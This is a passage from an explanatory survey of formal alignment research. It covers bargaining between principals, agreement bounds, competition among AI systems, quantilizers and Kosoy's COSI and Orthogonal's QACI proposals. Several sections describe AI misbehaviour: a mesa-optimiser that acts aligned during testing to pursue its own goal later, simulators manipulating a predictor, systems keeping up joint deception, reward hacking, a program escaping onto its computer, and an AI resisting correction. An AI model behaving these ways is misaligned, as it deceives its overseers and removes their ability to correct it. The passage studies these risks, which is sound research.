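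Suppose two sisters, Ana and Beth, share a robot that can work 12 hours a week. Ana gets 3 units of utility from each hour it works for her, and Beth gets 1 unit from each hour it works for Beth.

| Rule | Ana's hours | Beth's hours | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 12 | 0 | 36, 0 |
| Nash, with nothing for either if they disagree | 6 | 6 | 18, 6 |
| Nash, if Beth could get 4 hours elsewhere | 4 | 8 | 12, 8 |

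The equal-weighted sum gives Ana every hour because her numbers are larger. Nash's rule first gives each sister what she would have without a deal, then, in this example, divides the remaining hours equally. In the last row, Beth would refuse the equal-weighted sum because she would do better on her own.

The Nash outcomes are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, because each maximises a sum in which Beth's weight is three times Ana's. But with those weights, every division of the hours gives the same total, so the weights alone don't determine what the robot should do. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists this among the problems that a theory of bargaining over a machine would have to address. He suggests changing the utilities very slightly so that the edge of the region curves and each choice of weights has a single best point.

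The disagreement point makes a deal acceptable to both sides, but it also rewards whoever can more easily walk away. Beth gets two extra hours because she has an alternative, whether or not she needs the help more. She also has a reason to claim an alternative she doesn't have, as Critch points out.

### When the principals disagree about facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone has the same beliefs, but people who own something together often have different ones. Under Criterion A, a single user judges an AI by her own utility function and beliefs. Two users with different beliefs can each judge the same policy this way, and Critch and Russell study the policies that are Pareto optimal by those two judgments.

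Suppose a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing how a coin lands. Alice thinks the probability of heads is 0.9, and Bob thinks it is 0.1. Each values cake in proportion to its size, and the robot starts by giving them equal weight. One policy is to give the whole cake to Alice after heads and to Bob after tails. Before the toss, each expects 0.9 of a cake under this policy, so their expectations total 1.8 cakes even though there is only one. An even split would give each of them half.

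In general, after observations $o$, a Pareto-optimal agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[u_1\mid o,a]+w_2P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[u_2\mid o,a]$$

where $P_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_1$ are the first principal's probabilities and expectations, given what the agent has already done. The agent judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's weight by the probability that she gave to what has happened. After heads, the weights stand in the ratio $0.5\times0.9$ to $0.5\times0.1$, so Alice's is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, and the robot gives her the cake.

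The proof again starts from the edge of the region of possible policies. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises $w_1\mathbb{E}_1[u_1]+w_2\mathbb{E}_2[u_2]$, with both expectations taken before the toss. Each person's expectation is a sum over the agent's possible observations, with each term multiplied by the probability that person gives to the observation. The agent can choose its response to each observation separately, so in each choice, each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to that observation.

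Critch and Russell use slightly different utilities to show that an agent with fixed weights can't do as well. The cake is red or green, and a whole cake has utility 30, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. The bet gives each person an expected utility of $0.9\times30=27$, compared with 20 for an even split. If Alice's fixed weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the agent splits the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below 1/3, Bob always gets the whole cake, and if it is above 2/3, Alice does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the agent is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person, but no way of breaking the tie gives both people 27.

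Small disagreements do not always lead to a bet. If Alice had given her colour a probability of 0.6 and Bob had given it 0.4, a bet would be worth only 18 to each of them, so the agent would split the cake.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) present the same framework for reinforcement learning. They also built a simple agent of this kind and examined how it behaved in a small environment.

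### Whether the shift is fair

The best argument for shifting the weights is that both principals want it, so nobody has to impose it on them as a reward for good judgement. Critch points out that if they choose any other kind of policy, they pass up a change they would both welcome.

But Alice and Bob both want the bet only because at least one of them is wrong. In the version with utilities of 20 and 30, an onlooker who thinks the two colours are equally likely expects the bet to give each person 15, which is less than the 20 each would get from sharing. Whatever probability the onlooker assigns to red, at least one person's expected utility from the bet is 15 or less. A designer who cares about how Alice and Bob will actually fare therefore has a reason to refuse a policy that they both request.

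The shift can also become extreme. If the robot sees three independent tosses land heads, Alice's weight is 729 times Bob's. This ratio applies to everything the robot does afterwards, so Bob could lose nearly all his influence over decisions about his medical care because he was wrong about coins. He might then try to get out of the arrangement. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled.

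The result also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. If Bob is confident because he has examined the coin, Alice should learn from that before she bets. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information. The shift is much easier to defend between well-informed partners who have discussed their disagreement than when one of them had less access to evidence.

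### The cost of reaching agreement

If people and machines first discussed their beliefs until they agreed, they would have less reason to bet. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much communication they would need to reach agreement.

In his model, $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, consider $M$ objectives. Each objective $f_j$ gives every possible state of its task a score from 0 to 1, and each agent starts with its own beliefs about which state is the real one. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They succeed if, for every objective and every pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

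$$\Pr\big(\,|\mathbb{E}_i[f_j]-\mathbb{E}_k[f_j]|\le\varepsilon\,\big)>1-\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference they will tolerate and $\delta$ is the probability of failure they will accept.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs at least

$$\Omega\big(MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits, where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". Twice as many objectives double this minimum, and twice as many agents quadruple it. The bound holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He also gives a procedure by which such agents always succeed. They pass their expectations around until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior, and then continue from that prior until their estimates are close.

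Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that designers should look for a small set of values people can agree on. The five ranked utility functions in his work on corrigibility are meant as such a set. The general bound supports this conclusion only if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance because it grows with the number of possible states. For 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 66 million bits if the constant is one. Computers can exchange that much data, about 8 megabytes, in moments. But if all the agents were people answering yes-or-no questions, each would have to answer about 660,000.

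Communication becomes much more expensive when there are many states. For one natural class of procedures, Nayebi raises the minimum to

$$\Omega\big(MN^2[D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)]\big)$$

where $D$ is the number of states in the smallest task and $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. Agents that learn about each other's beliefs only by sampling face a further problem, since they may need about $1/\nu$ samples to detect a difference of size $\nu$. If they differ only about a hazard with a probability of one in a million, they may need about a million samples to find out. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and he recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. The recommendation is sensible, but the inference goes too far. The theorem shows that agents can miss rare states,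 and harm also requires that a system reach one of those states and do something bad there.

A reader of Nayebi's work objected that prior knowledge could make agreement easy to reach. A language model's training text already contains a great deal about what people value, so the trained model may need only a short pointer to the right part of what it has learned. Nayebi replied that such a pointer is an index into a very large set of possibilities, and that the bits needed to distinguish them must be supplied during training if not afterwards. The reader answered that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, and estimated that 30 trillion words or word fragments of training text contain about $10^{15}$ bits.

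The reader's argument is stronger on how much information must be exchanged in practice. Nayebi's second bound contains the factor $\nu$, so training that brings a machine's beliefs closer to people's also reduces the minimum exchange. His general bound covers the worst possible starting beliefs, and doesn't show that a machine which begins close to agreement must exchange much more. But, as his reply points out, the information has to come from somewhere, and training text may not contain what a particular group wants.

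Agreement in this model is also weaker than alignment. The agents agree about how well a state scores on each objective, but they may disagree about which objective matters more. Ana and Beth could agree exactly on how much each would gain from an hour of the robot's time and still both want the hour.

### Several agents serving one person

Competition between agents may help a person even if none of them is aligned with her. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, use a weighted sum for this purpose, but they combine the utilities of several AI systems to approximate those of one user. Their condition requires nonnegative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

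$$\Big|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

for every action $a$ the user might take and every state of the world $y$. Here $u$ is her utility function and $U_i$ is that of the $i$th system.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Say there are three companies, and every treatment uses exactly one company's drug. Each system's utility is the benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. No single system is aligned with the doctor, but their biases cancel in the average, which is always the patient's benefit plus 0.1. The condition therefore holds exactly with $c=-0.1$.

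Each system commits to a way of conversing with users. In one version of the game, the user works out how well she would do with each system and picks the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, she gets at least what a perfectly aligned system would give her, less $2\varepsilon$.

To see why, suppose she does worse than that in some equilibrium. Any system could switch to the conversation rule of a perfectly aligned one, and she would then choose the system that switched. In equilibrium no system gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities doesn't rise either. But that average plus a constant is within $\varepsilon$ of her own utility, and the switch would raise her utility by more than $2\varepsilon$, so the average must rise. This is a contradiction, so no such equilibrium exists. In the doctor's case, if the system she uses recommends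 its sponsor's drug too often, at least one competitor would gain by offering honest advice.

Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who talks to all the systems, if a perfectly aligned system could teach her which action is best. A third result covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly and is more likely to choose better actions, but doesn't always choose the best one. This guarantee has extra error terms and requires another assumption about how her information relates to the systems' information.

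The condition fails when the systems share a bias. If all three also gained 0.3 whenever the doctor renewed her subscription, every weighted average would contain that 0.3. The smallest $\varepsilon$ would be 0.15, and the guarantee would allow her to lose up to 0.3. Collina and colleagues show that if each system's errors are independent and average to zero, a large enough group will probably meet the condition. With ten actions, ten states, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a 5 per cent chance of failure, their formula requires 415 systems. Real markets have far fewer leading developers, and the errors of their systems are unlikely to be independent.

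Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of AI systems match a user better than the best single system. In one test, a language model prompted to judge like an ordinary person represented the user and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, while 100 reworded versions of the prompt represented imperfect AI systems. The best combination with nonnegative weights had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single version. In a second test, where the target was average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 75 per cent. A simple average of the film raters did worse than the best single rater, so the choice of weights matters. In a third test, combinations of nine language models matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than the best single model did.

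These tests measure average error, but the theorem needs the error to be small for every action and state. As the example of the hundred plans showed, the two can be very different. Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of small games with five or six systems. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In most of the games, adding a second system helped her considerably.

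The equilibrium is a strong assumption. The user must judge correctly how well each system would serve her, and the systems must find their best strategies in a very complicated game. The guarantee also applies only if the systems play the game once. If they play repeatedly, they could keep up a joint deception by threatening any system that breaks it, as threats can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

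### When a group counts as one agent

All these results assume that the individual agents are already identified. But a company is made up of people and also seems to pursue goals, and a person may have conflicting drives that behave somewhat like separate agents. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. Kulveit has no complete test for when a group counts as an agent, but in practice he uses Dennett's test of whether treating the group as an agent helps to predict what it does. By this test, a company usually counts as an agent and a crowd in a shopping centre doesn't.

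Kulveit wants the theory to represent groups and their members as the same kind of mathematical object, with beliefs and goals. It should also describe conflict between levels, such as a company that becomes more capable of pursuing its goals by making its employees less capable of pursuing theirs. Harsanyi's theorem meets the first requirement when the members share beliefs and settle on weights for their utilities, because the group then has beliefs and a utility function just as each member does. If their beliefs differ, an efficient group will seem to change its goals whenever one member predicts better than another.

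A reviewer of Kulveit's piece offers a toy model in which a choice shows intent if it is the only best choice for some beliefs and some utility function. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss, each may have a good reason, such as expecting her opponent to anticipate any definite choice. But the pair shows no collective intent, because tossing two coins gives the average utility of the four possible results, and choosing the best of the four directly would be at least as good. If both players choose heads, the pair does show intent, since that could be the result it values most.

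Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has a related idea called coalitional agency, in which a larger agent is a coalition of smaller ones that keep their own goals. Neither proposal is a finished theory yet. A good theory could show when an AI may treat a family, or a person with conflicting drives, as a single principal, and when it has to bargain among the parts.

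## Searching for an agent aligned with people

A designer can use a definition of alignment to judge an agent that already exists. Under Criterion A, for example, she judges how well the agent does according to her own utility function and beliefs. But nobody knows how to write, line by line, a capable agent that meets this criterion, so she has to search for one.

The search needs a space $\Pi$ of candidate programs, a score $S(\pi)$ for each candidate, and a procedure that returns a candidate with a high score:

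$$\hat\pi\approx\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}S(\pi)$$

Training a neural network is a search of this kind. The candidates are the possible settings of the network's weights, the score is its success on the training tasks, and the procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the score. If the score were exactly the quantity in Criterion A, the highest scorer would be aligned with the designer by definition. In practice, she can score a candidate only on the tests she runs, and must predict how it would score in other situations. Either kind of score can differ from the quantity in Criterion A, even if she has described her goals perfectly.

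### When the search returns an optimiser

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a search for a good program may return a program that itself searches for plans to achieve its own goal. They called such a program a mesa-optimiser.

Suppose designers want a program that carries meals to hospital patients. They score each candidate by the share of patients it feeds in a thousand test runs, and in every run the patients wear blue gowns and nobody else does. A program that plans routes to people in blue gowns gets full marks, and so does one that plans routes to patients. If the hospital later gives patients green gowns and surgeons blue ones, the first program will still plan routes well, but it will take the meals to the surgeons. The scores were accurate for the test runs, but those runs couldn't distinguish between the two goals.

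A search may tend to return planners because a short program that can plan will handle all the wards, including new ones, while a list of the right movements for every ward would be very long. The planner's goal may be wrong for a similar reason, since a blue gown is easier to recognise than a patient.

More varied tests would expose the program that follows gowns, but they may not expose one that can tell it is being tested. Suppose a program has a goal unrelated to patients, and expects 100 days of tests followed by 10,000 days of unsupervised work. If it pursues its own goal on the first day, the search replaces it, but if it serves the patients until the tests end, it has 10,000 days to pursue that goal. A high score is then evidence only that the program can identify what the designers want. Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for this kind of deception: the program's goal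 concerns what happens after the search has finished with it, it has a model of how the search selects programs, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Their argument shows how a good score could mislead, but doesn't establish how often a search would return such a program.

### Agents inside a hypothesis

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, found a problem that affects even AIXI, which isn't produced by training. AIXI's prior gives every program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. Some short programs simulate a universe from simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of those universes. If the beings work out that predictors like AIXI exist elsewhere and rely on short programs, they can try to influence those predictors. They predict what some AIXI will observe and write their predictions in a part of their universe that a short program would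 read as its output. They make these predictions accurate until an important decision depends on the next one, and then write whatever serves their own ends.

AIXI can't reject this program before its first false prediction, because until then it makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis. AIXI gives more weight to whichever program is shorter. To use invented numbers, suppose a true description of our universe takes 300 bits, and picking out AIXI's camera from everything else in that universe takes another 250. The beings' universe takes 320 bits, including the place where they write. They imitate only data streams that feed important decisions, so picking out the right stream takes just 150 more. The true program is then 550 bits long and the manipulative one 470, so AIXI gives the manipulative program $2^{80}$ times as much weight. AIXI will drop that program after its first false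 prediction, but one false prediction may be enough to manipulate AIXI.

A real predictor could never run a program that simulates a universe, and a prior that also penalized running time would give such programs much less weight. This is the most obvious objection, but a capable AI could take the simulation seriously without running it, by reasoning about what simulators would probably want. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes the name "metacosmology" for the study of which simple laws produce intelligent life, what those minds would want, and what resources they would have. How much an AI knows about this would determine how far potential simulators could influence it. Kosoy considers using the same knowledge to build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but thinks this might be very difficult.

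*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* traces the problem to a feature of AIXI that Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege. Physicists judge a theory's simplicity by the equations for its particles or fields. AIXI judges it by the length of a program that produces AIXI's observations, which is like preferring the theory that most briefly describes the colours on one person's retina. This gives AIXI a special place in every universe it considers, and gives simulators a reason to target that place. Christiano's argument led Kosoy to formulate the problem of Cartesian privilege, which her proposal tries to remove.

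### Quantilizers

A simpler precaution is to search less hard, as does the quantilizer, an agent Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions that the designer considers fairly safe, such as what a person might do in the same position. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random.

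In the example of the hundred plans, the agent's favourite plan is the person's worst. The person gets 0 if the agent takes its favourite, an average of 49.5 if it picks any plan at random, and an average of 85.5 if it picks at random from its ten favourites.

| Plans the agent chooses among | Chance of plan 100 | Person's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Top 2 | 50% | 49.5 |
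| Top 5 | 20% | 78 |
| Top 10 | 10% | 85.5 |
| Top 14 | 7% | 86.4 |
| Top 50 | 2% | 73.5 |
| All 100 | 1% | 49.5 |

A quantilizer gives an action $a$ in the top fraction the probability $\gamma(a)/q$, and gives all other actions zero. For any cost function $c$ that is never negative, its expected cost is therefore limited:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. If actions drawn from the base distribution cause a disaster one time in a million, actions drawn from its top thousandth cause one at most one time in a thousand.

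No other rule gets a higher score with the same protection. Suppose the designer insists on the bound for every possible cost function. For each action $a$, one of these functions assigns a cost of 1 to $a$ and 0 to every other action, so the agent can't take $a$ with a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$. The agent does best under these caps by filling them from the top of its ranking downward, as a quantilizer does. We can also view the agent as playing against an opponent who picks the worst cost function, and Kosoy observes that quantilization is a special case of infra-Bayesianism, in which agents plan for the worst of a set of possibilities.

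The bound weakens as the search grows more selective, because a search with a smaller $q$ can multiply the risk of a disaster by a larger factor, up to $1/q$. Suppose a useful plan turns up only once in a billion draws from the base distribution. The designer then needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find it reliably. If a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, the bound on its probability rises to 1,000, which rules nothing out because probabilities never exceed 1. The risk also multiplies over time if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Choosing from the top half at each of 20 steps can make a bad sequence about a million times more likely.

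This is a serious limitation when searching among programs. Nearly all random settings of a neural network's weights do nothing useful, so a search that finds a capable network must be extremely selective, and the quantilizer's bound gives no protection against a learned optimiser. The quantilizer helps more when ordinary behaviour is already good and the designer wants only a moderate improvement.

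### What superimitation is

The search could also look for an agent that imitates people's ordinary behaviour. An agent that copied a person accurately would probably be about as safe as that person. Kosoy suggests that imitation might produce AI close to human ability before anyone understands general intelligence. She thinks such AI would be hard to improve much further, except by running it faster, removing some of the noise in human behaviour, or simulating someone on a good day.

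In superimitation, the imitator receives another agent's policy and is meant to pursue the same goals as that agent, but much more effectively. Kosoy introduced her proposal for building an aligned AI this way as PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), then called it physicalist superimitation, and now calls it computational superimitation (COSI).

The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* goes as follows.

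1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it.
2. Decide which of them is the user. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses, counting in each one the utility of its own user.
5. Optionally, infer each possible user's prior as well, and let all the possible users bargain.

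This informally describes a function to maximise, and nobody has an algorithm that could maximise it. Kosoy hopes that one will exist, by analogy with learning programs that can come close to the best Bayesian policy in some simple environments without tracking every hypothesis.

### Finding the agents

An engineer who wants a machine to learn from a person usually connects it to a camera or some other sensor. The machine then has to identify the boundary between the person and her surroundings. Her outputs might be her muscle contractions or the electrical signals at the edge of her brain, and her inner monologue might count too. The machine could also mistake the sensors for the person it is supposed to serve. No amount of observation will show what she would do in situations that never arise.

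COSI avoids the sensors by looking for the user among the computations that the universe runs. The bridge transform from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* would identify which programs are running, and ADAM, Kosoy's measure of agency, would then identify which of those are agents. In this framework, an agent is a program, which determines what the agent would do in every situation, including those that never happen.

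Kosoy and Appel have defined the bridge transform and proved many of its properties, but the combined "agent detector" is still a plan. ADAM is uncomputable, and Kosoy doesn't know how the detector would work for humans in practice, though she suspects that it would treat part of a person's inner life as exchanges with an internal computer. The detector also needs a threshold high enough to exclude thermostats and insects, but one set too high may also exclude a person on a bad day.

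### Identifying the user

In the original PreDCA, the AI looked for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from ever running. These include the person who switched the AI on, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable and distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. Kosoy therefore wanted a rough classifier, perhaps drawing on neuroscience, to sort precursors into humans, irrelevant agents and hostile ones. The AI would discard any hypothesis with a hostile precursor, since that hypothesis probably described a simulation designed to manipulate the AI. She had no concrete plan for building the classifier.

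The definition of a precursor also had a flaw. Suppose a hypothesis includes the claim that a certain woman builds the AI. To test whether she is a precursor, the AI has to assume that she doesn't build it, which contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggested also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the woman's decision open.

Later versions instead identify the user by causal closeness, as the agent with the shortest and tightest causal loop to and from the AI in its earliest moments. Suppose the AI is switched on in a room with its user, who can read its screen while it watches her through a camera. If the AI displayed one of sixteen letters at random, she would learn four bits about its choice within a second, while a man in the next building would learn nothing about it for hours, if ever. The AI can run the same kind of test in its model of the universe by supposing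 that one agent acts at random and measuring how much information about that action reaches another agent, and how soon.

The AI should consider only the user's past from before it began to influence her, so, as under Criterion A, it gains nothing by changing what she wants. Several programs may fit the same past, and Kosoy would probably choose between them by simplicity.

No theorem yet shows that this method finds the right person. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agents. The rule about discarding hypotheses makes another agent's presence more dangerous. If a colleague is also in the room and the method counts both people as users, the AI discards the true hypothesis and plans for the false ones that remain. A manipulative simulator could also try to arrange its world so that the simulator itself looks like the user.

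### Inferring what the user wants

The third step uses ADAM again to find the utility function that best explains the user's program. Kosoy conjectured that this determines the function almost uniquely, but the conjecture is false as stated, and nobody has proved a replacement. Access to the user's whole program doesn't solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann had already assumed that the observer knows everything a person would do.

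*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a further difficulty specific to superimitation. The AI can presumably infer the user's goals more or less perfectly only if she is an ideal agent, but then nobody can improve on what she does. If she makes mistakes, the AI's errors about her goals may harm her more than its greater skill helps her, leaving her worse off than she would be without it.

The theory therefore needs to explain where the imitator's advantage comes from. More sensors and more possible actions would help, but Kosoy finds this answer disappointing, since the AI should also be able to think better. In her preferred model, both agents have an internal computer on which they can run programs and learn from the results. The imitator's computer is faster, so it can discover consequences of the user's goals that the user hasn't had time to work out. No one has yet proved that the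 gain exceeds the loss from errors.

The user may also not fit the framework. Kosoy considers the possibility that people are Cartesian agents, who value things from their own point of view, while the AI values computations. The AI would then have to translate the user's goals into preferences about computations. Under the original monotonicity principle, it would have had to ignore a user's horror of simulated suffering. Ogren's 2025 revision, the most substantial recent change to the theory behind the proposal, removes that restriction but leaves open whether people value only computations.

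### Choosing a policy and bargaining

If we leave aside the infra-Bayesian treatment of uncertainty, the fourth step chooses the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{\Theta}P(\Theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\Theta,\pi}[U_\Theta]$$

where $\Theta$ ranges over the hypotheses that the AI has kept, $P(\Theta)$ is the prior probability of each, and $U_\Theta$ is the utility function of the user it contains. The AI thus treats its uncertainty about whom it serves like any other uncertainty. As it learns more about its surroundings, most of the hypotheses stop mattering.

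The sum combines the utilities of different possible people, so Harsanyi's problem of weights arises again. In an early version, Kosoy suggested either normalising the functions or holding a vote on policies, with each hypothesis weighted by its probability. She hasn't settled on a method.

The optional last step uses Nash bargaining, with the policy from the fourth step as the disagreement point. It matters only if people care about what happens in worlds other than their own. Suppose there are two possible users, in two possible worlds, and each considers both worlds equally likely. The fourth step gives each user a utility of 10 in her own world and 0 in the other's, for an average of 5. Suppose the AI could also do something in either world that lowers the local user's utility by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If it does so in both worlds, each user gets 9 in her own world and 3 in the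 other's, for an average of 6. Both would agree to this before knowing which world was real, although they can never meet. For a given disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution doesn't depend on how each user's utility is scaled, but the disagreement point itself still does.

A single user is a simplification, and Kosoy leaves the extension to groups as an exercise. She speculates that it may be unnecessary, because the AI could arrange cooperation between everyone who might have affected its creation. But this gives nothing to people who had no influence over the project. Kosoy has separately proposed rules for a group that builds aligned superintelligence on its own. The group would mainly commit to never making anyone predictably regret supporting the project or not opposing it. It would also obey international law, with an exception for some prisoners and another for when breaking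 the law was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war. When a commenter objected that the main rule left room to punish people who hadn't helped, she agreed that the group should also rule out threats. These are promises by the builders that the mathematics of COSI doesn't enforce.

### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy prefers COSI mainly because she knows of no other proposal with a convincing account of how to keep hostile agents out of the AI's hypotheses. Her account depends on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, according to which two agents of the kind described in infra-Bayesian physicalism will come to similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

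AIXI-like agents needn't agree in this way. Suppose Alice is a powerful AI and Bob is her user. Simulators gain much more by deceiving Alice than by deceiving Bob, so Alice has good reason to think she is observing a simulation, while Bob has little reason to think he is. Because each treats their own position as privileged when measuring simplicity, they can keep disagreeing even if they see nearly the same things.

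A physicalist agent doesn't assume it has a privileged place in the universe. It considers which universes run its program, wherever that program may be. Alice watches Bob closely, so anyone who simulates her observations in enough detail must simulate Bob too. Bob must therefore count that simulation among the places where he might be, just as Alice does, and the two give it similar credence. If Alice acts on beliefs that Bob would share, she meets the epistemic half of Criterion A, even if those beliefs are wrong. Any hypothesis that could turn her against him is one he would also have accepted.

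This argument has several gaps. The simulators might get by with a crude copy of Bob that fools Alice but isn't detailed enough to be him. Kosoy answers that a copy Alice can't tell from the real Bob would have to be fairly good, and that the agent detector could accept crude copies. In an early version, she was also unsure whether the conjecture would require Alice and Bob to have similar utility functions. That would make the reasoning circular, since their agreement is supposed to help ensure that Alice serves Bob's goals. The framework also lacks a rule for updating beliefs, so "come to similar beliefs" can only mean that the agents behave as if they had. Finally, Alice may make an irreversible mistake before she and Bob have converged.

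The conjecture covers hostile agents within hypotheses, and a reader asked about those that might arise elsewhere. A practical AI couldn't check every hypothesis, so it would use shortcuts to choose which to consider, and a learned optimiser might be hidden in those shortcuts. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the correct hypothesis. This answer is consistent, but it makes the protection against learned optimisers depend on an algorithm that nobody has found. If engineers had to find it by training a large neural network, the problem that Hubinger and colleagues described would return. Kosoy acknowledges that modern reinforcement learning often doesn't clearly separate learning a model from using it to choose actions.

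Another danger is that the AI runs a program that breaks out and takes over its computer. Kosoy hopes to give the AI reasonable beliefs about this risk, so that it neither ignores the danger nor refuses to compute anything. She suggests slightly randomising the code it runs each time, which would make a carefully aimed exploit less likely to work, and compares this to quantilization.

### Orthogonal and QACI

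Orthogonal, a research organisation in agent foundations, has a similar plan. The first step is to write a goal entirely in mathematics, such that an oracle with unlimited computing power would act well by pursuing it. The second is to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and pursues it with limited computation. Orthogonal rejects goals that point to a concept inside the AI's own model, because the concept may break when the AI learns more or rewrites itself. It wants a goal that stays aligned from some point onwards.

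Its best candidate for the first part is QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. A researcher saves a long random file, called the question. Perhaps a day later, she saves a second file, called the answer. The formal goal uses these files to specify what she would have saved as the answer if the question file had contained some other string. That string might be a request to work out what goal a powerful AI should have. If she needs more than a day, she can save her notes as the next question, for another imaginary version of herself. The chain can continue until one of them returns a utility function for the AI to maximise.

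The AI only has to estimate how these imaginary days would turn out, without anyone running them, and its estimates should improve as it learns more.

COSI looks for a person among the computations in each hypothesis, while QACI looks for a file, which is a much better-defined target. A particular random string of 1,000 bits has a one in $2^{1000}$ chance of appearing in a given place by accident. QACI also doesn't need to work out which utility function best explains a person's behaviour, because it lets her think about what she wants and write down her conclusion. For example, a woman who buys a cake every morning could explain that she would prefer not to.

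QACI depends on how well its imaginary researcher thinks under strange conditions. Small errors may build up along the chain. If each day had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the result and the work took 1,000 days, it would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time, unless later versions of her caught earlier mistakes. The AI also needs a prior over possible worlds to locate the files. Simulators could put copies of the files in a world they control and change the researcher's answers, so QACI has to deal with malign hypotheses too.

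Both proposals specify a goal before anyone knows how to build an agent that will pursue it. Orthogonal thinks this is the right order and expects AI built by current methods to end up with goals nobody chose. It also doubts that its own plan would save the world in more than half of possible futures, or perhaps even in more than a tenth. If an ordinary search produces the AI that accepts formal goals, someone will still have to show that it pursues the goal it was given and not another one that led to equally good test results.

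### Criticisms and CORAL's conditions

David Matolcsi, who wrote a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023, argued that the monotonicity principle follows naturally from infra-Bayesianism, not just from one construction of it, and that this counts against the framework. Ogren's revision shows that infra-Bayesian agents don't have to obey the principle, but the revision has a defect of its own, so Matolcsi's objection still has some force. Kosoy has conjectured that a few natural axioms single out the rule of planning for the worst case. If true, this would give a reason for the rule beyond its convenience.

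Another criticism is that the AI might not accept correction. Kosoy concedes that once the AI is confident it has identified the user and her goals, it will defer to her only as far as those goals require. It would then be like the robot in the off-switch game that is sure of its plan, and a mistake in any earlier step could be impossible to undo. Kosoy thinks that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this risk. A related drawback is that the AI uses only the user's past, and people change their minds about what matters. The AI would allow for this only if her utility function already assigns value to her later reflection.

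In 2026, a critic wrote that very few people understand COSI's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that its developers wouldn't decide on their own that they had solved alignment and start building. Kosoy answered for herself and CORAL, her research group. They do hope to build a superintelligence from COSI or some descendant of it, but only when four conditions hold:

- The theory is much more developed than it is now.
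- They have tested its assumptions thoroughly in theory, by reducing them to a simple core, working out their consequences, and connecting them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
- They have tested the assumptions in practice on scaled-down models, with inspection tools that also come from the theory.
- They can't wait for stronger evidence, because other projects are about to produce unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

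CORAL would support a worldwide moratorium that also applied to CORAL. Without one, CORAL doesn't promise to wait for academic consensus, which Kosoy expects will never come.

If other projects came close to superintelligence while the theory was still immature, the first three conditions would forbid CORAL to build, whatever the danger from its rivals. The weak point is that CORAL would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, and a group would be most tempted to judge generously in the circumstances that the fourth describes. Kosoy says that CORAL wants thoughtful criticism from other researchers. For now, the first condition alone rules out building anything, because COSI is still an informal model by the classification in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and the next stage is a rigorous toy version with completely unrealistic assumptions.

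## Whether the formal work helps with real AI systems

Kosoy's group won't build anything until its theory is much more developed, while the leading AI companies improve their systems mainly by trial and error. The theory can help with those systems only if its results apply to trained neural networks and arrive in time.

### The case for theory

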